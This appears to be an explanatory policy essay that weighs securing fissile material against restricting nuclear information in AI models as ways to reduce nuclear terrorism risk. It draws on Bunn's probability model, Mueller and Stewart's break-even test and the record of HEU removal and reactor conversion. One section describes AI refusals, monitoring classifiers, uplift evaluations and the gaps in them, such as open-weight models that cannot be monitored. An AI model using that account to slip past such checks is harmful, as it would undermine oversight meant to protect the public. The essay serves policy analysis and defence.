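# Restricting nuclear information in AI models or securing fissile material: which reduces nuclear terrorism risk more per dollar?

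## What are the two kinds of protection, and why is fissile material called the main barrier?

A government, foundation or AI company can spend its next dollar or hour of expert time on two kinds of protection against nuclear terrorism. Fissile material security keeps terrorists from getting the uranium or plutonium that every nuclear bomb requires. AI information controls keep AI models from helping them build one. Governments have run material security programmes for decades, using reactor engineers, guards, customs officers and diplomats. The AI controls are only a few years old, and AI companies do most of the work.

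The National Academies' *Nuclear Terrorism* (2024), a study ordered by the US Congress, lists several kinds of attack: detonating a state-built weapon, detonating an improvised nuclear device (a crude bomb that a group assembles from stolen material), scattering radioactivity with a "dirty bomb" that causes no nuclear explosion, and attacking a nuclear plant. Its committee judged a dirty bomb likelier than either form of nuclear explosion, and far less deadly. It did not foresee an imminent attack with a stolen weapon or an improvised device. The case for spending on prevention rests on the scale of the harm. *Preventing Nuclear Terrorism* (Bunn, Malin and colleagues, 2016) estimates that one nuclear explosion in a major city could kill tens or hundreds of thousands of people. Both kinds of protection apply to the improvised device, because a group that builds its own bomb needs both the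 material and the know-how.

### The materials

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope (a form of the atom with a particular mass) that reactors and uranium bombs depend on. Enrichment raises that share. Ordinary power-reactor fuel is enriched to between 3% and 5%, according to *High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium (HALEU)*, a Q&A from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Uranium enriched to less than 20% is called low-enriched uranium (LEU). The upper part of that range, from 5% to 20%, is high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU), which some research reactors use now and many advanced reactor designs call for. Uranium enriched to 20% or more is highly enriched uranium (HEU), and it becomes more usable in a weapon as the share of uranium-235 rises.

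The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) also uses the 20% threshold. Its safeguards glossary classes HEU as "direct use" material, which can go into a nuclear explosive without further enrichment, and LEU as "indirect use" material, which cannot. If LEU replaces HEU, a thief would therefore need an enrichment plant to make a bomb from the stolen material.

Plutonium occurs in nature only in traces. Reactors produce it when they irradiate uranium fuel, and it stays mixed with intensely radioactive waste products until a reprocessing plant separates it. Separated plutonium and HEU together make up weapons-usable material. They are the two most common materials that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. *Global stocks and production of fissile materials, 2024*, by Friess, Kütt and colleagues, describes such materials as essential to every type of nuclear explosive, from the earliest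 fission weapons to thermonuclear ones.

### Why a terrorist group cannot make its own

Making either material takes large industrial plants and a specialised workforce, and the National Academies describe building and running such plants as "outside the reach of non-state actors". Matthew Bunn, a Harvard specialist in nuclear security, told a Canadian parliamentary committee in 2013 that 90% or more of the work and money in the Manhattan Project went into making the nuclear material, and the rest into designing and building the bombs (testimony reproduced on openparliament.ca). Few states have such plants. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Fissile material stocks* counts fourteen countries with uranium enrichment plants and five with civilian plants that separate plutonium.

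CSBA, a Washington defence think tank, compared four ways a group like al Qaeda might obtain a nuclear weapon and ranked making its own fissile material as by far the hardest and least likely. Otherwise, the group would have to steal the material, buy it or receive it as a gift, all of which involve a state at some point. The National Academies say the state could be complicit, its controls could fail, or the state itself could fail.

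### How much there is, and who holds it

The National Academies estimated that, as of May 2022, the world held about 1,250 ± 125 metric tons of HEU and 550 ± 10 tons of separated plutonium. *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (International Panel on Fissile Materials, 2026) gives the newest estimate, about 1,240 tons of HEU and 570 tons of plutonium at the start of 2025. The apparent fall in HEU is far smaller than the uncertainty in the estimates. The growth in plutonium is more certain because it appears in governments' own declarations. The National Academies found that civilian stocks had risen by more than 17 tons since 2020.

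The National Academies cite IAEA figures of 25 kilograms of HEU or 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for one device. Twenty-five kilograms is about one fifty-thousandth of the world's HEU, so the danger depends less on total tonnage than on where the least secure few kilograms are. *Preventing a Nuclear 9/11*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology written as George W. Bush began his second term, proposed judging each site by whether it holds enough material for a bomb, how easily a thief could use that material, how good the security and accounting are, and how serious the local threat is, since security that is adequate in Canada might not be in Pakistan.

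Who owns fissile material limits how much of it an outside funder can help secure. About 1,100 of the 1,240 tons of HEU are in weapons or available for them, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials. The other 140 tons include fuel reserved for naval and research reactors, American material waiting for dilution, and only about 4 tons in countries without nuclear weapons. International inspectors cover those 4 tons and another 3.8 in France, less than 1% of the world's HEU. By contrast, about 430 of the 570 tons of plutonium are outside weapons use. Much of this is in Britain, France and Japan, and inspection or monitoring arrangements cover 165 tons of it. Inspections are meant to detect governments diverting material and do not provide guards.

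### Four steps to an attack

Before a group can carry out a nuclear attack, it must decide to try, get fissile material, make a device, and deliver the device to its target. Failure at any one of these steps prevents the attack.

Fissile material security works on the second step and, to a lesser extent, the fourth, because its detectors at ports and borders can also catch a finished device on its way to a city. AI information controls work mainly on the third step, where a group has to turn material into something that explodes, but they may matter at other steps too. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance* (2025), from the VCDNP, a disarmament research centre in Vienna, warns that an AI model could be a valuable resource for people seeking both to construct and to target a weapon of mass destruction, and targeting is part of delivery. Information can also affect the decision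 to try. The National Academies worry that the technical material already online could encourage groups to look for nuclear material. Neither kind of protection does much about hatred or apocalyptic belief, which fall to counterterrorism in general.

### What protects the material

HEU minimization means ending civilian uses of HEU and then removing or diluting what is left. Dilution mixes HEU with less enriched uranium to make LEU, which power reactors can burn. In its fiscal 2027 budget request, the Department of Energy describes its minimization programme as denying terrorists "the materials needed to produce a nuclear weapon". Removal protects a site more completely than any guard force can. Bunn told the 2013 Canadian hearing that taking all the material away from a site cuts the threat of theft there to zero (Standing Committee on Justice and Human Rights, *Evidence*, 2013).

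Reactor conversion is the part of minimization that removes a facility's need for HEU. Engineers redesign a research reactor's fuel, or the uranium targets used to make medical isotopes, so that the facility can use uranium that cannot readily go into a weapon. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the Energy Department agency that runs most of this work for the United States, reports in its 2024 plan *Prevent, Counter, and Respond* that all the major producers of molybdenum-99, an isotope common in diagnostic scans, have switched from HEU to HALEU targets.

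Physical protection and accounting cover material that stays where it is. Guards, barriers, sensors and staff vetting are meant to stop a theft or slow it until help arrives. Measurements and records show whether any material is missing, which matters most against an employee who takes a little at a time.

Smuggling detection offers a second chance to catch nuclear material after other protections have failed. It puts radiation detectors at border crossings, ports and airports and trains the police and customs officers who use them. The National Nuclear Security Administration says it recently supplied 51 counter-smuggling systems to law enforcement agencies. Specialists do not rely heavily on detection. Issues in Science and Technology called border detection unreliable because the materials are small and give off little radiation, and argued that keeping them from leaving their sites is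 the most effective approach.

### What restricts the information

A refusal is when a model declines a harmful request. Developers train this behaviour into the model, so it is present wherever the model is used and adds little cost per conversation. A classifier is a separate AI system that monitors conversations and flags or blocks those it classifies as dangerous. It provides a further check when the model fails to refuse, but it must run on every exchange it covers, and it will sometimes block an innocent question from a student or reactor engineer.

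A nuclear evaluation tests, often with the help of government experts, how much a model could help someone make a nuclear or radiological weapon. The developer and the government use the results to decide whether anything is worth blocking, and where, but the evaluation itself doesn't block anything. It tries to measure uplift, which is how much the model increases a person's or group's chance of success compared with using textbooks, search engines and other sources.

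All of this assumes that the developer controls users' access to the model. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it on their own machines. The developer can still evaluate the model and train it to refuse dangerous requests before release, but cannot monitor those users' conversations or recall the model afterwards.

### The claim that material is the main barrier

Bunn and colleagues wrote that building a crude bomb "would not be easy" but is potentially within the powers of a technically sophisticated group, and that "the main barrier is getting hold of the needed nuclear material". Their claim is that the material is very hard to get, and that the rest of the job, though hard, is not hard enough to rely on as protection.

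The view that fissile material is the main barrier rests mainly on government studies. The Office of Technology Assessment, a former research arm of the US Congress, concluded in a passage quoted by Issues in Science and Technology that a small group with no access to secret literature could possibly design and build a crude device. Bunn and colleagues recount that within weeks of the September 2001 attacks, American intelligence agencies judged a crude bomb to be "well within" al Qaeda's capabilities if it could get the plutonium or HEU. A National Academies committee, which also reviewed classified information, formally found that acquiring enough HEU is the most difficult step in building an improvised device.

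These sources are less independent of one another than their number suggests. For the view that a terrorist group might manage the construction, the National Academies cite Wier and Bunn (2006), *Terrorist Nuclear Weapon Construction*, and the 2016 Harvard report relies on the same article. No group has ever tested that view. Al Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo both had money and made serious efforts to get nuclear weapons, but there is no credible evidence that either obtained a bomb or the material for one. That fits the claim that material is the main barrier, but it would fit equally well if making the device were also beyond such groups. Bunn himself told the Canadian committee that the work would take a well-organised group able to sustain a long project, with some knowledge of physics, considerable knowledge of explosives and some skill in machining. The Islamic State reportedly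 spent more than a year trying to buy "red mercury", a substance that does not exist, and Bunn and colleagues took this as a sign that the people involved had no real nuclear expertise.

Thieves have also gotten past this barrier, taking kilogram quantities of plutonium or HEU more than once. Security has improved a great deal since then, and Bunn (2021) reported in *Twenty years after 9/11, terrorists could still go nuclear* that a decade had passed without a major seizure. Fewer seizures probably mean fewer thefts, but they could also mean that fewer thieves get caught.

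Even if fissile material is the main barrier, the next dollar may be better spent elsewhere, because the highest barrier is not necessarily the cheapest to raise. As a hypothetical example, suppose a group that has decided to try has a 1 in 100 chance of getting the material and, if it does, a 1 in 2 chance of making a working device. Its chance of doing both is 1 in 200, and halving either chance lowers that to 1 in 400. The better purchase is therefore whichever halving costs less, even though the group is fifty times less likely to succeed at getting the material than at making the device once it has it. Bunn has built a fuller probability model on this kind of reasoning.

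On this view, securing fissile material could greatly reduce the risk because nothing can replace highly enriched uranium or plutonium. A group that cannot get either one cannot build a nuclear bomb, whereas a group denied information by an AI model may find it in a library or recruit someone who has it. How often it could do so is a question about uplift, the help a model gives beyond what other sources provide.

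However, a lack of money may not be the main obstacle to securing material. More than half of the countries that once had weapons-usable material have already given it up, and the rest are unlikely to be easy cases. Two decades ago, Issues in Science and Technology argued that the obstacles were "more political and bureaucratic than budgetary". Its example was security equipment for Russian warhead storage sites, which sat in warehouses for more than four years while Washington and Moscow argued over about $50 million in installation costs and how much access American staff would get. Russia has since left the joint programme that returned Russian-origin HEU from other countries, and the United States has no dedicated programme for consolidating military material abroad, which is where most of the world's HEU is.

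## How can the two be measured on one scale?

The benefit of securing fissile material or restricting nuclear information in AI models can be measured as the reduction in the expected annual loss from nuclear terrorism, which is the yearly probability of an attack multiplied by the damage it would do. If an attack had a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year and would cause $1 trillion in damage, the expected annual loss would be $1 billion. A funder can compare how much each measure would reduce that loss with how much the measure would cost.

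### Bunn's model of the risk

Bunn (2006), in *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism*, estimated the probability of an attack by splitting it into steps. His model starts with the terrorist groups that want to carry out nuclear violence and have at least some chance of succeeding. In any year, each group may make a serious attempt to get a weapon or the material for one. It can try a theft by outsiders, a theft with help from insiders, a purchase on the black market or a request to a state. If the attempt succeeds, the group still has to make a working device, then deliver and detonate it. The chance that a single attempt ends in an attack is

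Ps = (Po × Pos + Pi × Pis + Pb × Pbs + Pn × Pns) × Pw × Pd

Each pair inside the brackets covers one route: outsider theft, insider theft, the black market or a nation-state. The first number in a pair is the probability that the group chooses that route, and the second is the probability that the route works. Pw is the probability of turning the material into a working explosive, and Pd is the probability of delivering and detonating it.

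If groups make A attempts a year on average, and every attempt has the same chance of success, the probability of at least one attack in a year is

Pc = 1 − (1 − Ps)^A

The chance that one attempt fails is 1 − Ps, so the chance that all A attempts fail is (1 − Ps)^A. With Bunn's example values for the four routes, each attempt has a 20% chance of obtaining material.

| Route | Share of attempts | Chance of success | Contribution |
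|---|---|---|---|
| Theft by outsiders | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Theft with insiders | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| Black market | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 |
| Gift or sale by a state | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| All routes | 1.0 | | 0.20 |

Bunn assumed two groups, each with a 30% chance of making an attempt in a given year, so A is 0.6. He put the chance of making a working device at 40%, the chance of delivering and detonating it at 70%, and the damage at $4 trillion, which includes part of the economic and political aftermath worldwide. Each attempt has a 0.20 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 5.6% chance of ending in an attack. The probability of an attack is therefore 3.4% per year and 29% over ten years. Multiplying the ten-year probability by the damage gives an expected loss of $1.17 trillion per decade, or about $117 billion a year.

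Some of these inputs are better supported than others. Bunn counted between three and six known acquisition attempts over the previous fifteen years. With two groups active for most of that time, that is 10% to 20% per group per year, and he used 30% to allow for undetected attempts. Without that allowance, the ten-year probability would be between 11% and 21%. He conceded that a 20% success rate on the black market may look too high, given how often sellers had tried to pass off worthless items as bomb material. The 40% chance of making a device, which is the number AI is most likely to change, is not based on any track record.

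Bunn used the model mainly to compare policies. In one run, he assumed that security upgrades halved the success rate of both kinds of theft and cut black-market success by 40%. The chance of obtaining material would fall from 20% to about 11%. He also assumed that groups would notice their worse odds and make 20% fewer attempts. Together, these changes would cut the ten-year probability from 29% to 14%. Most of the drop comes from making material harder to get, which alone would cut the probability to 17%.

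In another run, a counterterrorism policy eliminated a fifth of the groups and made the rest 40% less likely to succeed. Bunn's paper gives a result of 9.4%, which makes counterterrorism look clearly better than the security upgrades. But his calculation starts from 0.034, the yearly probability of an attack, when it should start from 0.056, the chance that one attempt succeeds. Using 0.056 gives about 15%, which makes the two policies almost equally effective.

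Bunn assumed that a few groups make a few attempts and look for weak targets, whereas some earlier models treated the risk as proportional to the number of facilities or the quantity of material. Under Bunn's assumption, a site with enough material for a thousand bombs is only slightly more dangerous than a site with enough for ten. Removing 1% of the world's HEU could cut the chance of theft by much more than 1% or by almost nothing, depending on how well guarded that HEU was.

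### Mueller and Stewart's test

Knowing the size of a risk does not tell a government which protections are worth buying. Mueller and Stewart (2014), in *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending*, proposed a test that uses four quantities: the probability of a successful attack, its consequences, the degree to which a measure reduces the risk, and the measure's cost. A measure is worth buying if

probability × consequences × risk reduction > cost

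Because the probability is so hard to know, Mueller and Stewart calculated how often attacks would have to happen without any protection for the spending to pay for itself. They applied this test to the roughly $75 billion a year that the United States had added to its domestic counterterrorism spending since September 2001. Assuming that money halved the risk, it would pay for itself only if the country would otherwise suffer about 300 attacks a year on the scale of the Boston Marathon bombing. The threshold is much lower for nuclear attacks, at about one every seven years for an explosion costing $1 trillion at a port, or one every 33 years for an explosion costing $5 trillion at Grand Central Station in New York.

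Mueller and Stewart concluded that the $75 billion was probably not justified. A small programme passes the same test much more easily. A measure costing $25 million a year that halved the risk of the Grand Central attack would justify its cost even if the attack would otherwise happen only once in 100,000 years.

The consequences include deaths, which Mueller and Stewart convert into money at the common value of $6 million to $7 million per life. A study for the Department of Homeland Security suggested doubling that for deaths from terrorism. The value chosen affects how much is worth spending, but not the comparison between guarding material and restricting AI, because both would prevent the same deaths.

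Mueller and Stewart also point out that governments generally adopt the most cost-effective measures first. They cite a study of shopping centres in which the cheapest measure, having people report suspicious packages, cut the risk by 60%, while costly and inconvenient bag searches cut it by only 15%. More money for a programme with an excellent record can therefore achieve little if the programme has already taken its most cost-effective measures. A funder needs to know the marginal cost-effectiveness, the risk reduction that the next dollar would buy.

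### One formula for both kinds of protection

Bunn's separate routes matter when a government is choosing between, say, stronger fences and better staff vetting. A comparison with AI controls needs only their total, so four factors are enough:

annual risk = A × M × K × D

A is still the number of serious attempts per year. M is the chance that an attempt obtains material, K is the chance that a group with material makes a working device, and D is the chance that it delivers and detonates the device. Bunn's values give 0.6 × 0.20 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 3.36% a year, almost the same as the 3.4% from his longer equation. Multiplying the annual risk by the damage gives an expected annual loss, L, of about $134 billion. This is somewhat more than Bunn's $117 billion because his ten-year figure counts at most one attack per decade.

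Suppose a material measure cuts M by a fraction m. If m is 0.1, the chance of obtaining material falls by a tenth. Since the other factors stay the same, L falls by a tenth too:

saving from a material measure = m × L

AI controls prevent an increase in risk, so their saving takes one more step to work out. Let L be the expected annual loss if AI models gave no help, and suppose that unrestricted models would raise K by a fraction u, the uplift. The chance of making a device would then be K × (1 + u), and the expected loss would be (1 + u) × L. If controls prevent a share s of the increase, the expected loss is only (1 + (1 − s) × u) × L. Subtracting one from the other gives

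saving from AI controls = s × u × L

For example, if AI would raise a group's chance of making a device by 20% and controls prevent half of that increase, the controls save 10% of L. The 20% increase is relative, so it would raise a 40% chance to 48%, not 60%.

L appears in both savings, so a funder can compare the two using only the proportional change that each buys per dollar: m divided by its cost, and s × u divided by its cost. The comparison does not depend on which barrier is higher. For example, a $25 million programme that cuts M by 0.1% is as good as $25 million of AI controls that prevent a tenth of a 1% uplift.

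Uplift has a ceiling. Because K is a probability, K × (1 + u) cannot exceed 1, so u cannot exceed 1/K − 1. At Bunn's 40%, AI could raise the chance of making a device by at most 150%, which would make success certain. If K were 1%, the ceiling would be 9,900%. So the easier people think it is to build a bomb once a group has the material, the less they can think AI could add to the risk, even in principle.

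Even if an AI model guaranteed that a group with fissile material could build a working device, the group would still need to get the material. With Bunn's other values, such a model would raise the annual risk from 3.4% to 8.4%, which is A × M × D.

Success with one kind of protection also lowers the absolute value of the other. If L were $1 billion, the uplift were 20%, and controls prevented half of that uplift, the controls alone would save $100 million a year. If a material programme had already halved M, the same controls would save only $50 million, because half of the attempts that AI might have helped would now fail for lack of fissile material. Likewise, halving M would save $600 million a year if AI were unrestricted, but $550 million if the controls were in place.

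The formula is simplest when each measure changes only one factor, but a measure may change several at once. Bunn expected groups to make fewer attempts when theft looked harder. By the same logic, an AI model that made building a device look easier might encourage more attempts. The model might also help directly with getting material or delivering a device. These effects multiply, so a 20% increase in K together with a 10% increase in A would raise the risk by 32%.

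### What a $25 million programme has to achieve

The break-even reduction is the smallest proportional cut in risk that would justify a measure's cost, and it equals the annual cost divided by the expected annual loss, L. For an illustrative programme costing $25 million a year, and Bunn's expected loss of about $117 billion a year, the break-even reduction is about 0.02%. The programme would pay for itself if it prevented one in every 4,700 attacks that would otherwise occur. Almost any sensible measure could pass this test, so the test helps very little in choosing between them.

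If the probability of an attack is one in a million per year and the damage is still $4 trillion, L is only $4 million. The $25 million programme then costs more than six times the expected loss, so it would not be worthwhile even if it eliminated the risk entirely. Below a probability of 1 in 160,000 per year, no programme at that price can justify its cost by reducing the existing risk. AI controls could in theory still be worthwhile below that threshold, because uplift can exceed 100%. At one in a million, though, they would have to stop AI from making a group more than seven times as likely to build a working device.

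Many measures to secure fissile material are one-time purchases with lasting benefits, so their cost has to be spread over time before it goes into this calculation. *The Cost of Living*, a 2004 National Interest article by the economist Matthew Weinzierl, instead calculates how much a government could pay up front and still earn a 5% annual return. Halving a 0.5% annual risk of a $1 trillion attack would be worth about $80 billion. At the same 5% rate, a one-time cost of $500 million is equivalent to $25 million a year if the benefits last indefinitely.

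### How far apart the estimates are

In a chapter for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, John Mueller argues that nuclear terrorism is very unlikely. He says terrorists have shown little interest in nuclear weapons. A computer recovered from al Qaeda showed a budget of only $2,000 to $4,000 for research on weapons of mass destruction, whereas Aum Shinrikyo appears to have spent $30 million on making sarin gas. He thinks a state is very unlikely to give terrorists a bomb, because investigators could trace it to its source. A group that wanted to build its own would have to corrupt insiders who might betray it, recruit skilled people without arousing suspicion, keep a workshop secret for months and then smuggle the bomb to its target. Mueller also cites two senior physicists at Switzerland's Spiez Laboratory, who concluded that a group without state support could hardly build one.

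Mueller quantified this argument by listing 20 steps that an atomic terrorist would have to complete, and he estimated the overall chance of success at less than one in a million. Multiplying an even chance across 20 steps gives odds of about one in a million, while a one-in-three chance at each step gives about one in 3.5 billion. A fairly small disagreement about the typical step can therefore change the estimate more than three thousandfold.

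Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist, objected in *A Response to Nuclear Terrorism Skeptics* (2009) that Mueller had misunderstood how to combine such probabilities. He pointed out that a group must complete some of the 20 steps before it can try to get material, so for any attempt that takes place, the chance of success at those steps is 100%. Other steps are unnecessary, such as placing a technically skilled team in the target country in advance. Mueller also assumed that someone would notice a theft, but in none of 18 documented cases of seized HEU or plutonium had anyone reported the material missing.

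These are good objections to Mueller's list, but they do not show that the probability is high. To argue that it is, Allison relied largely on expert judgement, including his own view in 2004 that an attack within a decade was more likely than not. He also cited Bunn's 29% and noted that it matched the average answer in Senator Richard Lugar's 2005 survey of security experts. Bunn had called the match a coincidence. Bunn picked his inputs as a plausible example, so the agreement adds little support to either number.

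The physicist Richard Garwin, who helped design the hydrogen bomb, gave Congress an even higher estimate of perhaps 20% per year for the chance of a terrorist nuclear explosion in a Western city (quoted in Arms Control Wonk, *Dick & Matt on the P(Terror Farm)*, 2007).

The absence of an attack since then is stronger evidence against some of these estimates than others. If Garwin's 20% had held from 2007 onwards, the chance of reaching late 2026 without an attack would have been less than 2%. At Bunn's 3.4% a year, the chance of twenty years without an attack is about 50%, so the record is only weak evidence against his figure. Allison (2018) reported in the journal *PRISM* that he had bet $51 against $49 on an attack by the end of 2014 and had lost. He stood by the original odds, arguing that one toss of a slightly weighted coin proves very little, and gave a 51% or higher chance of an attack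 by the end of 2024. That decade also passed without one. If the odds really were 51% per decade, there would be a 24% chance of two decades in a row without an attack. The record does little to distinguish between the lowest estimates, since twenty years without an attack would be likely at one in a thousand, one in a million or one in a billion.

*Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk* (Downes and Hobbs, 2017) found that expert estimates of the annual probability differ by up to nine orders of magnitude, from Mueller's one in three billion to Allison's more than one in two. The upper figure is a mistake, because Allison gave those odds for a decade, which is about 7% a year. Correcting it barely narrows the range, because Garwin's annual estimate of 20% is about 600 million times Mueller's lowest.

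Downes and Hobbs call nuclear terrorism a "virtual risk", meaning one with so little relevant data that nobody can give it a meaningful probability. They do not think better analysts could settle the matter. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, and for rarer events experts can sometimes reason from similar cases. Downes and Hobbs argue that the similar cases for nuclear terrorism are too few and too different. For instance, they trace Bunn's black-market figures to the experience of just two groups, al Qaeda and Aum Shinrikyo, neither of which obtained any material.

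They also object to the structure of models like Bunn's, which multiply the probabilities of successive steps. Engineers use this method to study reactors, but terrorists, unlike reactor components, change their plans in response to new security measures. After airports installed metal detectors, hijackings fell, but terrorists turned to hostage-taking and assassination, and about as many civilians died as before. In Bunn's own values, insider theft contributes 0.09 of the 0.20 chance of obtaining material, so eliminating it appears to cut M by 45%. If the groups that would have tried it chose among the other three routes in the usual proportions, M would fall by only 21%.

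Bunn accepts much of this criticism. In his lecture slides *The danger of nuclear terrorism and what can be done about it* (2020), he warned that probability is a method for random events and that planned human actions are not random. He still considered such estimates useful for organising thought and finding weak points, which is close to the role that Downes and Hobbs would leave them. To show the range, he ran his model with pessimistic and optimistic inputs and got ten-year probabilities of 27% and 0.78%. The annual risk is about 40 times as high in the pessimistic case. The largest contributor is A, which is six times as high, while the chances of obtaining material, making a device and delivering it each differ by only about a factor of two.

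### Why a ranking can survive the dispute

The table compares two hypothetical measures that each cost $25 million a year. One cuts the chance of obtaining material by 1%. The other, a set of AI controls, prevents a 0.1% rise in the chance of making a device. Both percentages are invented. The table shows what each measure would save under four views of the risk, all of which assume damage of $4 trillion.

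| View of the annual risk | Expected annual loss | Break-even reduction | Saved by the material measure | Saved by the AI controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garwin, 20% | $800 billion | 0.003% | $8 billion | $800 million |
| Bunn in 2006, 3.4% | $117 billion (ten-year average) | 0.02% | $1.2 billion | $117 million |
| Bunn's optimistic case, 0.08% | $3.1 billion | 0.8% | $31 million | $3.1 million |
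| One in a million | $4 million | None possible | $40,000 | $4,000 |

The material measure saves ten times as much as the information measure in every row, so someone who agrees with Garwin and someone who agrees with Mueller could rank the two in the same order but would disagree on which to buy. In the top two rows, both measures are worth far more than $25 million. In Bunn's optimistic case, only the material measure is worth more than that, and at one in a million, neither is.

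A foundation that has already set aside money for preventing nuclear terrorism can therefore make many of its decisions with a ranking alone. A legislature deciding how much to set aside also needs an estimate of L, because a programme's value rises and falls with L. Weinzierl's estimates show that the limit can move widely even when assumptions differ less than Mueller's and Garwin's do. His $80 billion became $170 billion when he doubled the damage, and $30 billion when he instead assumed that the programme cut the annual risk only from 0.5% to 0.4%.

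Allison wrote that the difference between a 1% and a 20% likelihood is relatively insignificant, given the consequences. That is reasonable when deciding whether to do something cheap, but the twentyfold difference matters when deciding how much to spend. Mueller accepts that "sensible cost-effective policies" to lower the probability may be justified, so in practice he and Allison disagree partly about the size of the budget.

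In a 2005 paper on terror warnings, Edieal Pinker called it meaningless to weigh the costs and benefits of a defence without assessing how likely or how frequent attacks are (quoted in Baxter, Booker and Scouras, 2024, *Lessons from Analyzing the Lugar Survey*). Such an assessment is needed to decide how much to spend, but it matters less for ranking the two measures against each other.

A ranking of the two measures does not depend on how many groups are trying, how likely they are to deliver a device or how much damage they would do, as long as neither measure changes those things. It can depend on K, because the uplift depends on K. Suppose AI would add one percentage point to a group's chance of making a device. The uplift is 2.5% if that chance starts at 40%, but 100% if it starts at 1%. A sceptic like Mueller, who thinks construction is extremely difficult, has good reason to want less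 spent on preventing nuclear terrorism overall, but may also have reason to give AI controls a larger share of that spending.

The ranking also depends on estimates of m, s and u. The doubts that Downes and Hobbs raise apply to these too, but there is more evidence to base them on. Inspectors can test whether mock thieves get into a vault, and evaluators can test whether people do better on a technical task with an AI model than without one. Neither test requires knowing how many groups want a bomb. Using the results to estimate the change in a real group's chances still takes judgement, and the errors could be large. If the estimate for each measure could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, a tenfold advantage like the one in the table would not establish which measure ranks higher.

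## What does it cost to remove HEU and convert reactors, and what has it achieved?

Ranking the two kinds of protection requires an estimate of m per dollar, where m is the proportional cut in a group's chance of obtaining material. HEU minimization is a good place to start because the United States has published its budgets and results for decades. But the results are counts of reactors and kilograms, and a kilogram of irradiated fuel at the bottom of a pool adds far less to a thief's chances than a kilogram of fresh fuel in a poorly guarded store.

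### How a conversion works

Research reactors produce neutrons for experiments, training and medical isotopes rather than electricity. HEU suits them because it fits a lot of uranium-235 into a small core, which gives an intense supply of neutrons. HALEU contains less uranium-235 per gram, so engineers usually have to fit more uranium into the same space. If no existing fuel can do that, they must develop a new one and test samples in another reactor to check that it withstands irradiation.

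Once a replacement fuel exists, the operator calculates how the new core would behave and applies to the national regulator for approval. Staff then take out the old core, load the new one and test it. The old fuel is intensely radioactive and has to cool before anyone can ship it, so HEU can remain on site for years after a reactor stops using it. At the Advanced Test Reactor in Idaho, which runs on 93% enriched uranium, cooling takes about three years, according to *Department of Energy* (2026), an audit for Congress by the Government Accountability Office.

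Even a small conversion can take a long time. Japan promised at the 2016 Nuclear Security Summit to give up the HEU at the Kyoto University Critical Assembly, a low-power research reactor. The old fuel went back to the United States (National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), *45 kilograms of highly enriched uranium safely removed from Japan*). The university finished converting the reactor to HALEU only in late 2025, nine years after the promise (NNSA, 2025).

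Developing low-enriched fuel for the most powerful research reactors has taken more than two decades. In 2004, GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* found that 39 of the 105 reactors in the conversion programme had converted or were converting, while 31 had no suitable fuel. One candidate fuel had failed unexpectedly in testing, and GAO expected those 31 reactors to wait until at least 2010. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the National Academies' *Reducing the Use of Highly Enriched Uranium in Civilian Research Reactors* (2016) found that conversions had proved much harder than expected and that suitable fuels for the remaining reactors still did not exist. The report recommended converting in steps, with reactors that used weapon-grade uranium moving to a lower enrichment while work on the final fuel continued.

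Engineers are still testing that fuel in 2026 in the Advanced Test Reactor, which opened in 1967. GAO found that the reactor ran for an average of 121 days a year between January 2015 and March 2025. The US Navy, which regularly uses more than half of the reactor's testing capacity, needs it to run 200 days a year. The reactor's spent fuel storage is also nearly full, and the reactor will not be able to run beyond fiscal 2030 unless the Energy Department reconfigures that storage. These problems lie outside the conversion programme, so more money for that programme might not bring the fuel much sooner.

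Converted reactors also need HALEU for as long as they run. According to GAO's *Nuclear Fuel* (2026), NNSA provides it for research reactors in the United States and abroad, and for now much of it comes from diluting HEU. NNSA expects the HEU it has set aside for this purpose to run out around 2040.

### How a removal works

To remove HEU, governments first agree on where it will go and what the country giving it up will get in return, such as replacement LEU. Specialists then measure and stabilize the material on site and pack it into transport containers, while officials obtain permits for the journey. A plant at the destination may then dilute the uranium.

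The latest example is Venezuela, whose RV-1 research reactor shut down in 1991. *HEU removed from Venezuela* (International Panel on Fissile Materials, 2026) recounts that the United States took back the American fuel in 1998 and 1999, but fuel supplied by Britain stayed at the reactor, where it sat unused for almost 35 years. In January 2026 the Trump administration ousted and arrested President Nicolás Maduro, and the following month the US energy secretary visited Caracas and raised the matter of the remaining fuel. NNSA (2026) reported that its team and Venezuelan scientists removed 13.5 kilograms of uranium from the reactor less than six weeks after the team first visited the site. The operation took a few months. A British ship carried the uranium to the United States, where the Savannah River Site in South Carolina will turn it into HALEU.

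Some material has no obvious destination. NNSA has developed a mobile system to dilute Norway's remaining HEU inside the country, leaving it in a form suitable for disposal there. NNSA also keeps two larger mobile facilities, one for uranium and one for plutonium, ready to deploy at short notice. Their crews train with the US military for removals from places where the local authorities may not be in full control.

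### What the programmes have achieved

By the end of fiscal 2025, NNSA had converted or verified the shutdown of 111 reactors and isotope plants, according to the Department of Energy's *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation FY 2027 Congressional Justification*. A conversion replaces HEU in a facility that would otherwise have kept using it, but some of the reactor shutdowns counted in the total would probably have happened anyway.

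NNSA also reports that since 1996 it has removed more than 7,350 kilograms of HEU and plutonium from dozens of countries, or confirmed that the material was permanently disposed of. If all of it were HEU, it would be enough for nearly 300 devices, using the IAEA's yardstick of 25 kilograms each. The National Academies counted 32 countries, plus Taiwan, that had given up all their weapons-usable material by 2018, and Venezuela has since done the same.

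The number of kilograms removed is a poor guide to how much the risk fell. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the largest shipment of HEU to the United States in NNSA's history was almost 700 kilograms from Britain. That was nearly a tenth of the 30-year total, but Britain is a nuclear-armed state with long experience of guarding such material. Nigeria gave up its last HEU in 2018 by returning just over 1 kilogram to China. That was too little for a bomb by itself, although a group could have tried to combine it with material from elsewhere.

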